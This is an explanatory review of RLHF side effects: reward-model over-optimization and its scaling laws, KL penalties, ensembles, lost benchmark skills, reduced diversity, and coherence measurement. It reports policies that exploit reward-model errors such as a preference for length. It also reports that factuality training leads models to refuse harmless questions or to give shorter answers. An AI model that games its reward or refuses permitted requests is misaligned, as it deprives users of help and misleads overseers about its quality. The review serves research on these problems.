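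With a larger reward model, *b* is smaller and *a* hardly changes. If *b* fell to 0.3 in this example, the peak would rise to 3.09 and occur at a KL divergence of 106. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

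The curve also fits DPO-style training, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the true reward and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In a simplified model, they prove that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

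$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Extra data helps slowly, too. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit set by the data by only 41%.

The researchers tested the formula by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no errors, and 95% to 96% when they did. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selecting the best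 of several responses, so developers can't use the result to decide how much divergence to allow in PPO.

### Limiting over-optimization

Raising the KL coefficient is the usual remedy, but it may help no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence without raising the true reward, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

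To decide when to stop training, a developer needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't trained on. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy with one and checked it with the other. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to this. However, each reward model learns from only half the data, and the check can't detect an error common to both halves, such as a preference for confident wording.

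An ensemble uses several reward models during training. If three of them score a response 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the average is 1.1, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score so that the policy isn't rewarded for a response that only some of the models overrate. Aouad and colleagues cite two groups that found ensembles reduce over-optimization, though one concluded that they don't eliminate it. Scoring each response with three reward models also takes three times the computation. And if all three learned from raters who missed the same false claims, the lowest score will be wrong too.

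Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kind of text it has to score. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × log *k* to the true reward, if *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and the distances add up. In the example above, dividing the same total distance into four rounds would raise the true reward at the old peak from 1.79 to 4.28, but they didn't test this prediction. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week, and crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly better. This method requires people to keep labeling throughout training.

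A common error in reward models is to keep rewarding length after it stops helping, which can happen if longer answers usually ranked higher in the training data. A developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, possibly because the policy learned to exploit other features.

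All these curves use a model's judgment as the true measure of quality. They leave out the errors people make when ranking responses, so real quality could start to fall sooner than the curves suggest.

### Lost skills

A policy can also get worse at tasks its reward never covered. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". After plain PPO, their models did worse than GPT-3 on four public tests:

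- SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage.
- DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic.
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description.
- A French-to-English translation test.

Adding the pretraining term, which rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, reduced the declines in performance on all four benchmarks. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other three.

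A larger KL coefficient worked less well. It significantly lowered the reward on validation prompts, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. The results were similar when the researchers measured drift from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a KL penalty measures the model's drift only on the training prompts. About 57% of the ranked prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text. Changing the reference model wouldn't help, since the penalty would still cover the same prompts.

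The pretraining term had little effect on which responses contractors preferred, but it required extra computation. The largest model also gave fewer truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA with the term than without it.

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF's effect on general ability depends on model size. Small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning fell sharply after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. RLHF also made models that had already been trained on code better at programming.

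On HellaSwag, plain PPO lowered the scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT, while RLHF raised those of Anthropic's larger models. Size alone doesn't explain InstructGPT's losses, since its largest version had 175 billion parameters. The two groups also used different training data and prepared their models differently before reinforcement learning, and neither tested which difference mattered.

The effect of a factuality reward also varies between models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with a variant of GRPO. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, MiMo-7B's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 52.5%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 50.0% to 47.5%. When the training checked only the final answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 43.3%. The researchers suspect that their data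 was worse than what Qwen3's developers had used, and that the new training therefore partly overwrote what the model had learned. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smaller changes may be noise.

A model can do worse on benchmarks without being less useful. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, even though InstructGPT was worse at translation and reading comprehension. Win rates alone would not have revealed those losses. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT's responses 78% and 79% of the time to those of two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on large collections of public language tasks.

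### Shorter answers and more refusals

A policy can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave a long answer a reward of 1 only if a language model found support for every claim in it. The table shows their results before and after training with a version of this method that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The last column is the product of the other two.

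| Model and test | Claims per response | Accurate claims (%) | Accurate claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied document | 8.5, 4.2 | 83.6, 93.1 | 7.1, 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6, 8.0 | 28.7, 75.7 | 4.8, 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, broad topics | 22.6, 14.7 | 89.9, 97.3 | 20.3, 14.3 |
| MiMo-7B, supplied document | 14.2, 5.4 | 85.2, 94.0 | 12.1, 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7, 11.3 | 19.1, 27.2 | 3.8, 3.1 |
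| MiMo-7B, broad topics | 23.3, 15.9 | 84.7, 91.2 | 19.7, 14.5 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but the number of accurate claims fell in all but one. With a supplied document, most of both models' claims were accurate before training, but Qwen3-4B then lost almost half of its accurate claims and MiMo-7B lost more than half. On biographies, most of Qwen3-4B's claims were false before training. Training removed errors and added some accurate claims.

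The share of Qwen3-4B's biographies without any false claim rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but a refusal counts as correct in this measure. The trained model refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions, so refusals may account for most of the improvement.

The reward already included a penalty of up to 0.2 for answers with little detail, but this was probably too small. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, as in the earlier example, an answer with five claims gets an average reward of 0.77 − 0.2 = 0.57 after the full penalty, while a detailed answer with 30 claims gets 0.21. The researchers had also removed the KL penalty, which could have helped keep the policy's answers close to their original level of detail.

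Two other rewards were also meant to keep answers detailed. The first rewarded a response when a language model rated it more informative than the original model's. It barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original model's long answers contained so many false claims that the rating model scored shorter ones higher. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's response. It made answers longer, but had the lowest accuracy of the methods on all three tests. A quality term therefore has to reward relevant detail without also rewarding filler.

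Refusing is easier to learn than answering correctly. On short trivia questions, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers fell quickly in the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy didn't start rising steadily until later. Stopping early to limit over-optimization could therefore produce a model that has learned to refuse but hasn't yet become much better at answering.

The short-answer results also give a rough refusal rate on harmless questions, since a response that is neither right nor wrong is usually a refusal. For Qwen3-4B, that share rose after training from 0.4% to 25.7% on TriviaQA and from 26.7% to 85.2% on SimpleQA, a harder set. Many of these refusals were appropriate. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, so training did not reduce the number of correct answers overall. On SimpleQA it fell from 2.7% to 1.8%, so the model answered few questions correctly before or after training.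 To measure excessive refusal, researchers would need to count the questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model refused.

The refusals also depended on the prompt. When Wang, Yang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and left it out of the test prompts, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt. A developer could then leave it out where a guess is more useful than a refusal.

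Training against harmful content can cause another kind of excessive refusal, where a model rejects an innocent request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Bai and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on avoiding harm leads to "safe" responses that don't address what the user needs. Most toxicity tests can't detect this, because they only score how a model continues a sentence. A test for it would count how many harmless but alarmingly worded requests the model refuses. Developers should also test the model on harmful requests, since a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

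Bai and colleagues also tried handling some refusals outside the policy, using a separate detector for unusual inputs. The detector could reject most harmful requests after seeing few or no examples of them. It also rejected strange requests, so harmless but unusual questions might go unanswered.

### Less varied responses

Policies also tend to give more similar responses after RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarized Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured variety by the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning between summaries, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted rather than implied one another.

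When summarizing the same post repeatedly, the PPO model produced much less variety in wording and meaning than the SFT model. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but the difference was much smaller. A third measure showed no meaningful difference. Tests on OPT, another model family, gave similar results at several sizes.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, without further training. The chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts, in wording and meaning, as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of variety across posts.

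In the experiment, a larger KL coefficient lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries, so developers can't assume that raising it will restore variety. A stronger KL penalty should instead keep the policy closer to the SFT model, whose outputs are varied, at least if training reaches the optimum. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

PPO also produced better summaries than the SFT model, as rated by GPT-4, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which weren't in the training data. In a separate experiment on following instructions, PPO's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar requests with several steps. A developer may accept less variety in an assistant that answers factual questions but not in one that writes stories. Low variety also makes GRPO less effective, because it learns from differences between responses to the same prompt.

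Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in instruction following. However, their measures suit short texts, and the RLHF model's longer responses made the comparison unreliable. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety in a model's next-token predictions from that in its finished responses. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so researchers who use only one measure can attribute a loss of variety to the wrong training stage.

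Picking the best of several responses leaves the policy unchanged. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this works well when the reward model is reliable on new text. They give toxicity as a likely example, because recognizing toxic text is probably easier than never writing it. However, the model has to write 16 responses for each one it delivers, and the method can't help if all 16 are bad.

### How coherence gets measured

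Few of these experiments measured coherence directly. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used a reward model's score, and Kirk et al. mostly used GPT-4's preferences. Ouyang et al. came closest by having people rate continuity. The model that people rated least toxic had the lowest continuity ratings.

Factual precision, perplexity and win rate can all fail to reveal that a text is badly ordered. Some of the biographies that Tian and colleagues' factuality-trained models wrote presented events out of order. If a biography describes a scientist's death, then her childhood, then her most famous discovery, and every claim is true, its factual precision is perfect, because a checker examines each claim separately. Its perplexity may hardly change, because most words are still predictable from the sentence they appear in. A judge might notice the odd order but still prefer the biography for its detail,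 so the win rate could rise.

People can also prefer text for reasons that have little to do with coherence. Crowdworkers preferred responses from Bai and colleagues' best model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The researchers caution against reading much into this result, and it doesn't show that the model's text was better organized.

Wang, Yang and colleagues included a basic coherence check in their reward, deducting 0.2 for meaningless repetition or garbled text. But an accurate, repetitive answer could still earn 0.8, while a clear answer with one unsupported claim earned at most 0. A larger deduction would discourage garbled text more strongly, but it wouldn't penalize a biography told in the wrong order. People would have to rate organization and relevance separately from accuracy and toxicity to catch that problem. Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings of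 continuity, so this is feasible at least for a final test, even if it would cost too much to use as a reward.
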